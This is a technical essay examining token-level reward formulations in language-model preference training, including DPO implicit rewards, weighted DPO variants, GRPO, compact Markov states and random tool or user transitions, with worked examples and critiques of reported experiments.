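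Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one and retains the most probable results. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those people had preferred. Keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five lowered the win rate again and made the summaries much longer.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimising a learned reward. Their explanation is plausible, but under the equation even a perfect search would maximise R plus β log π_ref, not R alone. At β = 1, a completion with reward 1 and reference probability 0.5 scores higher than one with reward 2 and reference probability 0.01. The growth in length is also hard to explain by likelihood alone, because adding a token never makes a text more probable. Many beam search programs divide the log probability by the length,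 which can favour longer texts.

The experiment compared beam widths on DPO models trained with three values of β. Beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain depended on the implicit rewards.

### Why likelihoods fall during DPO

DPO often makes the preferred replies in its training data less probable, which seems to contradict its purpose. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with the identity described earlier, that the average implicit reward for text drawn from the reference model is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average is zero when training starts and then becomes negative. In the two-token example, the average at the best policy is (0.76 − 1.24 − 0.24 − 0.24)/4 = −0.24, even though aa has become more probable.

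The identity concerns typical outputs of the reference model, which need not be the preferred replies. But developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred replies before DPO. Those replies then resemble its typical outputs, so their average log probability should fall.

The training curves fit this explanation. With this preliminary training, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected replies fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the rewards showed little overall trend, and those of the preferred replies stayed above zero.

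The explanation accounts for some decline, but it doesn't show that every decline is harmless. For the best policy, the average fall equals its KL divergence from the reference. A larger fall means the model has moved further from the reference than the objective requires, perhaps because the comparisons provide no information about most completions. The identity also doesn't determine which completions gain the probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO may move probability from all the texts in the data to texts outside it, which could cause overfitting.

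### Weighting tokens in the DPO loss

Several later methods use implicit token rewards to decide how much each token should count in DPO training. They replace the sum of log ratios for each reply with a weighted sum:

Σ w_t · β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t))

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the weights from two contrasting models, one that favours good tokens and one that favours bad tokens. The log ratio of the probabilities they give a token estimates its reward. The software limits this estimate to between −0.5 and 1.5 and takes the exponential, so a token in a preferred reply has a weight between 0.61 and 4.48. For rejected replies, the software reverses the sign, so low-scoring tokens get the largest weights.

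The most successful version obtains its two models by running DPO twice, once with the original labels and once with the preferred and rejected replies swapped. With LLaMA2-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, a safety classifier judged 96.7% of this version's replies to harmful requests to be safe, compared with 74.4% for DPO. The helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 8.0 and 7.9. With Mistral-7B, the share of safe replies rose from 81.2% to 98.7%.

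A version that needs less compute uses one model with two prompts, such as instructions to be harmless and to be harmful. It improved little on DPO and sometimes did worse. In the results table, all eight of its safety, helpfulness and general quality scores for LLaMA2-7B equal those of the baseline TDPO, so at least one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

Liu and colleagues also tested other weights on LLaMA2-7B. Equal weights gave a safe share of 74.9%, and random weights gave 21%. This gap may not show that the right tokens matter, because they drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so some were negative. A negative weight reverses the training signal for its token, which could by itself explain the low share. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each reply would be a fairer test, since it would change only their positions.

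They also report that the weighted reward of preferred replies rises during training, whereas it falls under DPO. But the weights are larger for tokens that are more probable under the good model, so the weighted sum can rise while the whole reply becomes less probable.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, need only one earlier DPO model. If r̂ is its implicit token reward, they use a weight of 1 + α r̂ in preferred replies and 1 − α r̂ in rejected ones, where α is a positive constant. The policy then moves more on tokens where r̂ agrees with the label of the whole reply. They had three models answer prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and used existing reward models, ArmoRM or PairRM, to choose the best and worst of five answers. These are the win rates against versions of GPT-4 on two sets of open-ended requests:

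| Model and judge of the training pairs | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: TGDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, TGDPO also did better in three of the four settings. In the other, Llama3-8B with ArmoRM, its win rate was 45.0%, against 46.3% for DPO.

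Zhu and colleagues then varied the source of the token rewards. DPO with β = 0.1 produced a weaker model than DPO with β = 0.01, winning 34.8% rather than 41.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But token rewards from the two models led to almost the same final win rate, 42.8% with the weaker model and 43.9% with the stronger, and both led to 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues regard this as robustness, but it could also mean that the improvement depends little on which tokens get the larger weights. A run with shuffled weights would help decide between these interpretations.

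TGDPO had a much larger effect when training continued until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 then dropped to 30.7%, about where the model had started, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. This suggests that the weights also protect against overtraining, which is useful even if they carry little information about individual tokens.

### How weights change the objective

DPO works because the value terms in the implicit rewards cancel along a completion. With weights, the sum becomes

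Σ w_t · [r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

and the values of intermediate prefixes cancel only if neighbouring weights are equal. Suppose the first token in the two-token example has weight 2 and the second has weight 1. At the best policy, the weighted sum is 2 · 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.954 for aa and 2 · (−0.240) + 0 = −0.480 for ba. Their difference is 1.434, although the rewards differ by 1. The predicted preference for aa is then 0.81 instead of the true 0.73, so the weighted loss moves the model away from the best policy.

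Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a leftover term remains in their derivation and argue that it can be dropped. The term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the logistic function always increases, so for one pair with a fixed winner the direction of improvement is the same with or without the term. But training averages over many pairs. If 73% of annotators prefer aa to ba, the average loss is lowest when the whole expression inside the logistic function equals 1. If the leftover term is 0.4, the policy's part should be 0.6, but dropping the term raises that target to 1.

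Weights also change the effective β. If every weight were 2, the loss would be that of DPO with β doubled. In the TGDPO experiments, changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's win rate by 6.9 points, more than the gain from token weights in any row of the table. A comparison between weighted and unweighted training should therefore tune β separately for each.

Real preference data are noisy and limited, so a loss with these weights may still produce a better model. But the gains are not evidence that DPO already had the right objective and only needed better credit assignment.

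### Comparing tokens after different prefixes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that these weighted methods still start from a preference between whole replies. Their method, TBPO, assumes instead that each token of the preferred reply beats the token at the same position in the rejected one, with probability

σ(S(s_w, a_w) − S(s_l, a_l))

where s_w and s_l are the two prefixes, a_w and a_l are the next tokens, and S is a token score. One version uses the reference model's Q-function as the score, and another uses its advantage.

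The prefixes usually differ after the first token, so terms that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel. For example, the second tokens of aa and ba are worth 2 and 1, but at the best policy their implicit rewards are 0.566 and 0, which differ by only 0.566. Adding the soft values of the two prefixes, 1.434 and 1, restores the correct difference of 1. The model's next-token probabilities don't contain these values, so for the version based on Q, Nguyen and colleagues add a small output layer to estimate them and keep its training from changing the rest of the model.

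This correction is sound, but TBPO's target policy differs from DPO's. TBPO scores each token as if the reference model will write the rest of the reply. In the two-token example, both first tokens lead to an average reward of 1 when the reference model writes the second, so TBPO's target policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The best policy starts with "a" 60.7% of the time because it also improves the second token. After the drift penalty, TBPO's target scores 1.22 and the best policy scores 1.24. The gap is small here, but could be larger when an early choice leads to a high reward only if the model handles many later tokens better than the reference model does.

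Using the reply's label at every position is also a strong assumption. If two replies differ only in an extra opening word, the method compares tokens from different points in the same sentence. And if a preferred reply begins badly but ends well, the method still labels its opening tokens as preferred.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TBPO gives better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than DPO and earlier token-level methods on instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. TBPO changes the preference model, the target policy and the family of loss functions together, so one can't tell from an overall improvement which change was responsible.

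### Step scores from final answers

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, but labelling each step of a solution takes much more work. Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed an implicit process reward model. They express the reward of a whole solution as β times a log ratio, as in DPO, and train the model on labels of right or wrong answers. They then score each step by summing the log ratios of its tokens.

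An identity gives these scores a meaning. Let R̂ be the implicit reward of a finished solution. The sum of the implicit token rewards from the prompt to a prefix s equals

β log E[exp(R̂/β)]

where the average is over the reference model's continuations of s. In the two-token example, the continuations of a have implicit rewards of 0.760 and −1.240, and log((e^0.760 + e^−1.240)/2) = 0.194, which is the implicit reward of the first a. A step's score is therefore the change in a soft average of the final rewards that could follow.

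This identity holds for any two models that give every token a positive probability, however well they are trained. The step scores are only as informative as R̂ is about complete solutions, including those not in the training data.

Cui and colleagues (2025) use such scores for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. They add the implicit token rewards to the reward for a correct answer and keep retraining the implicit reward model on the policy's new solutions. They report faster learning and better results in mathematics than with the answer reward alone.

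The shaping theorem does not cover this combination. The implicit token rewards of a completion add up to R̂, which varies between completions, whereas a shaping term must add the same amount to all of them. If R̂ were exactly R − V(x), the combined total would be 2R − V(x), which amounts to doubling the reward. Any errors in the learned reward R̂ become part of the objective. Retraining can reduce these errors, but it also changes the objective over time.

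### Why implicit rewards may generalise poorly

The theory of implicit rewards assumes a model that can represent any policy, so it doesn't predict how a real network will score replies unlike those in its training data. Razin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. The implicit models generalised worse, especially to replies reworded with the same meaning, such as paraphrases and translations. Razin and colleagues attribute this to a heavier reliance on superficial features of the tokens, and reject the alternative explanation that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

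The prefix tree helps explain this weakness. A paraphrase is a different path with different tokens, and an implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of those tokens. Raising the probability of one wording need not raise that of another. An ordinary reward model can give both wordings a high score if its internal representations of them are similar.

Their finding concerns the ranking of whole replies, so it doesn't directly measure whether token scores locate errors. But it weakens the case for trusting token scores, because a score that changes with the wording may mark an unusual phrase as an error or miss a false statement in familiar language.

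### Telling the explanations apart

Of these training experiments, Chan and colleagues' comparison comes closest to separating the possible causes, because all its methods gave each completion the same total reward. Its results support the claim that token-level rewards make learning faster and steadier. They give weaker support to the claim that these rewards improve credit assignment, for which the film reviews are the main evidence. Weighted DPO produced larger gains in some cases, but the weights change the objective, and the controls don't establish whether it matters which tokens receive which weights.

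A more decisive experiment would use several versions of the same token scores:

- *The original scores.*
- *Shuffled scores*, with the same values in a random order within each reply.
- *Equal scores*, with the same total for each reply.

For reinforcement learning, keeping the sum of each completion's token rewards at R(x,y) would leave the objective unchanged. For weighted DPO, researchers would also have to tune β separately for each version. If shuffled scores worked as well as the originals, the benefit could not come from identifying the right tokens.

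Credit assignment also needs a test that doesn't involve training. Annotators could mark the first error in each of many replies, and researchers could measure how often the lowest token score falls there. Paraphrasing the correct parts would show whether the scores depend on the error or the wording. The score should drop at the first irreparable mistake and stay near zero afterwards, so a method that keeps penalising later steps would fail this test even if it ranked the complete replies correctly.

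## Whether token-by-token generation is more than a one-step choice

Most current training gives a completion one reward and splits it evenly over the tokens instead of estimating what each one contributed. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this even split, combined with how states are defined, reduces the token-level decision process to a contextual bandit, the one-step problem in which a whole completion is a single action. A state is only the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so nothing can happen during generation that the model did not write. They conclude that writing tokens only assembles that single action, and that the usual training algorithm closely resembles supervised learning on the model's own answers.

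### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO normally trains a second network, often as large as the language model, to estimate the value of each prefix. GRPO compares completions with each other instead:

1. The model writes a group of completions for the same prompt, and completion i earns the reward R_i.
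2. The software computes an advantage for each completion, A_i = (R_i − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. Every token of completion i gets the same advantage A_i. The update raises the probability of tokens in above-average completions and lowers that of tokens in below-average ones.
4. The software compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the text. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount ε from 1 in the intended direction, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. A penalty for drift from the reference model completes the objective.

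If one of five completions is correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the correct one has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If four are correct, each has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has −2. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within the group.

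DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines GRPO with one probability ratio for the whole output, as in the one-step description. Samineni and colleagues use one ratio per token, averaged over the completion's length. The two versions clip differently. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, every token ratio is 1.001, but the ratio for the whole completion is about 2.7, far outside a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

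### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of given texts. In filtered iterative fine-tuning, the model writes the texts itself, a program keeps the correct ones, the model is trained on those, and the cycle repeats. To show that GRPO resembles this kind of fine-tuning, Samineni and colleagues drop the drift penalty and assume that all ratios stay inside the clipping range and that rewards are 1 or 0. GRPO then reduces to a weighted sum that raises the probability of correct completions and lowers that of incorrect ones. Their fine-tuning method does the same with equal fixed weights. It also keeps GRPO's ratios and clipping, and it skips groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong.

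The algebra is correct but doesn't depend on how the states are defined. The gradient of expected reward is the average of R(x,y) · ∇log π(y | x) over the policy's own completions. When R is 1 or 0, this is the update from fine-tuning on the correct completions. The same holds for a dice game with a single reward for winning, because the dice probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters. The resemblance to fine-tuning therefore comes from having one final reward and using whole-episode returns, and one could equally say that filtered fine-tuning on a model's own samples is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

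There is also a reason to give every token equal credit. If the whole reward R arrives with the last token and γ = 1, the rewards from any token onwards sum to R, so R is a noisy but unbiased estimate of each token's value.

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. These are the test accuracies in percent:

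| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Fine-tuning on correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
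| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.0 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, GRPO reached 92.1%, PPO 91.8% and fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers 91.5%. These close results support the claim that GRPO's varying weights matter little on such tasks. On Countdown, however, the 5.5-point gap for the larger Qwen-2.5 model is more than chance would usually produce on 1,000 test problems. When Samineni and colleagues tested the GSM8K-trained Llama-3.2-3B on the harder MATH-500 problems, GRPO scored 34.0% and the fine-tuned model 49.4%. They describe this difference as slight, but it is large. Training only on incorrect answers did as well as the other methods with the Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown.

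They also attribute the growing length of model answers to the even split. In the per-token version of GRPO, the software divides a completion's advantage by its length. An advantage of −1 then becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000, so each token is penalized less in a longer wrong answer. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under fine-tuning that included wrong answers, while correct ones grew only slightly. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone showed no such growth. But none of the runs removed the division by length, and the errors that remain as training progresses may come from harder problems, which could also make wrong answers longer.

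Dividing by completion length is a choice within the algorithm. It effectively replaces the completion reward with one that depends on length, and it would do the same in the one-step description. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division without changing the states, actions or transitions.

### What the two descriptions share

The objection is partly correct. The two descriptions allow exactly the same distributions over completions, with the same expected rewards, because the chain rule converts a distribution over completions into next-token distributions and back. A model that chose its whole text in advance could do just as well, since appending tokens gives it no new information.

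The one-step description is more convenient for some questions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable correctness checks, groups a model's possible answers into a few modes of reasoning and treats each mode as one option. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) keeps tokens as actions but claims that training needs only the total return of each completion.

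Treating each *token* as a separate one-step choice is a different simplification, and it needs a special reward. *An RL View of OPD* (2026), which analyses how a student model can learn from another model's probabilities, does this with the reward log(π*/π_ref). For that reward the soft value is zero at every prefix, so the immediate reward ranks the next tokens correctly. The paper notes that deterministic appending alone would not justify this simplification for other rewards. In the two-token example, both first tokens earn 0 under the original reward, so a learner that looked only at immediate rewards could not choose between them.

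Dividing the choice into tokens doesn't by itself reduce what a learner has to find out. In the two-token example, a one-step learner needs the rewards of four completions. A token-level learner with a reward only at the end needs the same four numbers, from which it can calculate the values of the two first tokens. The policies are equally large too. The table counts the free probabilities in a policy for completions of a fixed length from two tokens:

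| What the policy's choice can depend on | Two tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only, with the completion as one choice | 3 | 1,048,575 |
| The whole prefix | 3 | 1,048,575 |
| The number of tokens and the number of a's so far | 3 | 210 |
| The number of tokens so far | 2 | 20 |

Only merging prefixes makes the problem smaller. The neural network's ability to generalise between prefixes helps whether generation is described as one choice or as a sequence of choices, because the network computes a completion's probability token by token in both cases. If the token-level description makes learning more efficient, the gain must come from richer feedback, from choosing which prefixes to visit, or from merging them.

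### Feedback on each token

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compares two learners that search for the best completion of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens. The completion reward is log π*(y | x), where π* is an ideal model. This reward is the sum of log π*(a | s) over the tokens. One learner receives only the sum, and may have to try all A^H completions. The other also receives the value for each token. If π* gives some completion a probability of at least A^(−ξ), this learner needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) tries.

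The saving is possible because these token rewards are never positive, so the running total can never rise. If π* is the best policy from the two-token example, it writes aa with probability 0.534, so ξ is about 0.9 and the bound is 3.7 tries, which means three tries instead of four. A learner that tries ba finds that the first b has probability 0.393, so no completion starting with b can reach 0.534 and the learner can skip bb.

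This result depends heavily on the assumed reward. The reward log π*(a | s) already reflects everything that could follow the token, so whoever supplies it has solved most of the problem. If the learner instead received a token-level reward of 0 for the first token and R for the second, it would again need all four tries. The bound is also too large to be practical. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and π* gives each of the 100 tokens in the best completion a probability of about 0.34, then ξ is 10 and the bound is 50,000¹¹, or about 5 × 10⁵¹ tries.

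A second theorem shows that their method can learn a nearly optimal policy from comparisons of whole completions if token rewards are a linear function of known features. A completion's reward is then linear in the sum of its tokens' features, so fitting the comparisons is the same statistical problem in the one-step description.

The practical method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with that model's implicit token rewards. The last token also earns the score of a small reward model. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback data, Zhong and colleagues tested several placements of the reward. The scores are win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

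| Method | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A larger reward model's score at the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | DPO rewards at every token, the small model's score at the end | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's token rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | RTO's rewards, all paid at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | As RTO, but the last token pays back the DPO total | 27.5 | 19.2 |

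RTO and DDPO assign the same total reward to any given completion, so they are the same problem in the one-step description. However, RTO's results were 5.9 and 7.2 points higher than DDPO's. RS-PPO uses potential shaping with a potential of zero at the end, and its totals come from the small reward model alone. It did about as well as RTO, so changing the totals was not the main source of the gain. RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data. These results show that the placement of rewards affects learning. They don't establish that the DPO model found the right tokens, because no run used shuffled or equal token rewards.

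### Restarting from a prefix

A token-level learner can also estimate the value of a partial text. *VinePPO* does this without a value network by restarting generation from an intermediate prefix several times and averaging the final rewards. The average is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value under the current policy. In the two-token example with the reference model, continuations of *a* have reward 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the true value is 1 and the average of nine continuations has a standard error of 1/3. Every continuation of *b* has reward 1, so a single one gives the exact value.

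A one-step learner could in principle collect completions that happen to begin with the same prefix and compare them. For a long prefix this would take far too long, because the model almost never writes the same 500 tokens twice. Restarting generation from the prefix makes the comparison possible, but requires generating extra continuations.

The abstract of *VinePPO* reports that PPO's value networks often estimate the expected return poorly on reasoning tasks and barely beat a random baseline when comparing alternative steps. Training with estimates from restarts instead outperformed PPO and the other baselines on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, in up to three times less wall-clock time. It also reached higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy.

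This answers the claim that the process is *necessarily* a one-step choice, but common practice can still be described that way. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods assign credit from complete returns and that methods without a value network dominate. Most training therefore doesn't use the intermediate states, although they are available.

### Merging prefixes into compact states

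In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (March 2026), Yuan and Xie accept much of the objection, but they keep the sequence of decisions and replace the history with a compact state.

The simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The right action advances the learner, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, but one that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The first network has to learn 20 values, one for each pair of position and action, while the second has to learn that many different histories lead to the same position.

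The main experiments used three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to targets; and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs. Each action is a move, and the board is the state. After a short period of supervised training, the models trained with GRPO and earned 1 for a solved puzzle. The table gives the average success rate in percent over 128 attempts per puzzle:

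| Model and puzzle | Past moves only | All past boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 |

Giving the model the board accounts for much of the gain, and removing the history adds more. The board contains no new information, since the starting position and the moves determine it, but the model no longer has to compute it. During testing, a separate trained model supplied the next board, so the method didn't need access to the real puzzle.

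In Sokoban, the compact state also let Qwen3-4B solve puzzles it had rarely or never solved before reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 28% to 81%. With only past moves, the share fell from 22% to 4%.

Yuan and Xie then gave the learners the exact advantage of every move, which largely removes the credit assignment problem. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B still reached only 28.9% when given past moves, compared with 83.4% when given the board. The remaining gap must come largely from generalisation, because when the learner is given the board, experience on one route to a board helps with every other route to it.

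Yuan and Xie required the models to output each move without any reasoning text because the base model, when allowed to reason, often predicted future boards in its text. An ordinary language model can thus write a compact state into its prefix, and the experiments don't show how much of the advantage would remain if it were allowed to do so.

Their theory gives each learner an upper bound on the gap between its learned policy and the best one. Both bounds contain a ratio that measures how much more often the best policy reaches a situation than the current policy does. The situations are states for the compact learner, but for the learner that uses histories they are whole action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with length. Because these are only upper bounds, the larger one doesn't prove that learning from histories requires more data. The compact learner's bound also has an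 extra term, 2H³ε, where H is the number of moves and ε is the largest error rate of the model that predicts the next state. For 50 moves, this term alone exceeds 1, the reward for solving a puzzle, unless ε is at most 1 in 250,000.

Yuan and Xie allow histories to be merged into one state only if they lead to the same distribution of next states and rewards after each action, and they point out that ordinary summaries of a text don't guarantee this. A Sudoku board meets this requirement when the only reward is for solving the puzzle, but not if the reward also depends on never erasing a number. For a mathematical proof, they suggest using the set of established results as the state. This may work when the reward is for correctness, but not when it is for presenting the steps in a readable order.

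The two-token example shows the drawback of merging too many prefixes into one state. If the state records only the number of tokens written, the policy must choose the second token with the same probabilities after a and after b. This halves the number of second-token choices to learn, and what the learner finds after b also applies after a. But step rewards can no longer produce the example's completion rewards, because the value of the second token depends on the first.

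Even if training uses the true rewards, the merged policy can't choose *a* 88% of the time after *a* and 50% of the time after *b*. At β = 1, the best merged policy starts with *a* 64% of the time and writes *a* as the second token 78% of the time, whichever token came first. It scores 1.15 after the drift penalty, compared with 1.24 for the best policy on the full tree and 1 for the reference model.

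## User turns and tool outputs: when transitions are random

So far the model has written every token after the prompt. In a conversation, the user writes some of the later text, and an agent also receives search results, web pages and program output. Yang and colleagues treat transitions as deterministic in their survey, even though it also covers agents that use search engines and code interpreters. These agents write their queries and code as ordinary tokens, but the replies come from outside the model, and the same query can return different replies.

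Let the state s be the whole transcript, consisting of the prompt, the model's tokens and any text added by users or tools. Some tokens, such as the one that ends the model's turn, are followed by text from a user or tool. After such a token a, the added text is o with probability P(o | s, a), and the next state is s′ = (s, a, o). After any other token, o is empty and the transition is deterministic as before.

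The model no longer chooses every edge, but the states still form a tree if the transcript marks who wrote each part. Without these marks, a model that wrote a fake search result could reach the same string as one that received a real result. The transcript still contains the full history, and limits on the number and length of turns keep it finite, so a reward on the finished transcript remains Markovian.

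A user's next message also depends on aims that the transcript doesn't state. This doesn't break the Markov property, because P can be the distribution of next messages among all users who might have produced the transcript so far. A tool counts as random here if the transcript doesn't determine its output. This includes a search engine whose index changes every day, even if its software never draws a random number, but not a calculator.

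Text from users and tools also makes it harder to restart from a prefix. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call such resets trivial for text in *Regressing the Relative Future*. This holds for a simulated user, but a real person who repeats a conversation will remember the first one, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### How luck enters the return

Suppose γ = 1 and the model always writes the last token. The soft Bellman equations then change in only one place, where the value of the next prefix becomes an average over the possible outside texts:

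Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + E[V(S′)]

The derivation of the implicit token rewards now goes as follows:

1. Substituting Q into the formula for the best policy gives β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(S′)] − V(s).
2. Solving for the step reward gives r(s, a) = β log(π*/π_ref) + V(s) − E[V(S′)].
3. In the sum over a transcript, each V(s) no longer meets an equal term with the opposite sign. It meets the average that the process expected one step earlier.

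The result is

return = V(x) + Σ β log(π*(a_t | s_t)/π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + Σ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(S_{t+1})])

The last sum contains the luck terms, which measure how much better or worse the outside text turned out than expected and are zero wherever the transition is deterministic. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equation with whole turns as actions. It also shows that, with probability at least 0.9, the luck terms add up to no more than four times the square root of their summed variances.

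V(x) cancels when annotators compare two transcripts with the same prompt, but the luck terms generally don't. In the two-token example, suppose that a tool writes the second token whenever the first is a. The tool writes a for a good result or b for a bad one, with equal probability. The model must then end the text, which earns 2 after aa and 0 after ab. Starting with b still leads to a reward of 1. The first tokens a and b are now both worth 1 on average, so the best policy chooses each half the time, and V(x) = 1. The luck term is 2 − 1 = 1 for aa and 0 − 1 = −1 for ab.

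An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers aa to ab with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The model wrote the same tokens in both transcripts, the first a and the end-of-sequence token, so a DPO loss that scores only the model's tokens predicts σ(0) = 1/2 for every policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the token-level view could extend DPO to multi-turn conversations. The extension is exact when the replies are deterministic, but no policy can fit the preferences in this example.

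The harm comes from comparisons between different choices, since the comparison between aa and ab has the same loss for every policy. Suppose the tool returns a result worth 10 one time in ten and a worthless one otherwise. The average is still 1, so at β = 1 the best policy still calls the tool half the time. An annotator almost always prefers the result worth 10 to the safe reply, and prefers the worthless one with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Transcripts with the tool therefore win 0.1 · 1.00 + 0.9 · 0.27 ≈ 34% of the time, and the DPO loss is lowest when the model calls the tool with probability 0.34. A win counts the same however large it is, so the loss gives too little weight to rare successes and, for the same reason, to rare disasters.

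The size of this bias depends on what annotators judge. An annotator who judged the model's decisions rather than their results, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues, would see the same decision in aa and ab and choose each one half the time. Scoring only the model's tokens would then have the right form. A program that checks the final answer can't separate the decision from its result, so its labels always include the luck.

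### Rewards that the policy cannot tell apart

The general cause of the mismatch is S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but not their average. Skalse and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged but can change the preferences between complete trajectories. When the model writes text alone, each action has only one possible next state, so there is nothing to redistribute. With a random tool, an action can have several next states, so the best policy determines less of the reward than comparisons between trajectories do.

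In the example, changing the rewards of aa and ab from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1 leaves their average at 1, so the best policy stays the same. But the probability that an annotator prefers aa to ab falls from 0.88 to 0.5, so the best policy doesn't determine the preference probabilities. Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. Comparisons of the four transcripts determine three reward differences, but the policy has only two free probabilities, one for the first token and one for the second token after b, because the tool chooses the second token after a.

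The policy therefore no longer determines the preference probabilities, which DPO requires it to do. Two-stage training still works, because a reward model can score the whole transcript, including the tool's text, and learn that aa is worth 2 and ab is worth 0. Reinforcement learning then runs the tool and averages over its results. The comparisons contain enough information for both methods, but the policy that DPO trains cannot represent it.

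One might hope to close the gap by letting rewards depend only on the current prefix and token, the case in which Skalse and colleagues equate the invariances of policies and comparisons. This doesn't work on a tree with random transitions, because the reward of the next token can carry the tool's result. If B(s) is again the number added to every Q-value at prefix s, the matching reward is now

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + B(s) − E[B(S′)]

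Let B be −1 after aa, +1 after ab and 0 elsewhere. The reward for ending the text falls from 2 to 1 after aa and rises from 0 to 1 after ab. The reward for the first a doesn't change, because the average of B over the two results is zero. The old and new rewards both depend only on the prefix and the token. They have the same best policy but imply different preferences.

### When the tool or the users change

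S′-redistribution also limits what we can infer from a learned reward about a different environment. Developers may train an agent with a simulated user and deploy it with real ones, or replace a search engine after training. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities and used under another. Suppose we choose any target number for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For any true reward, some S′-redistribution of it has exactly these numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment.

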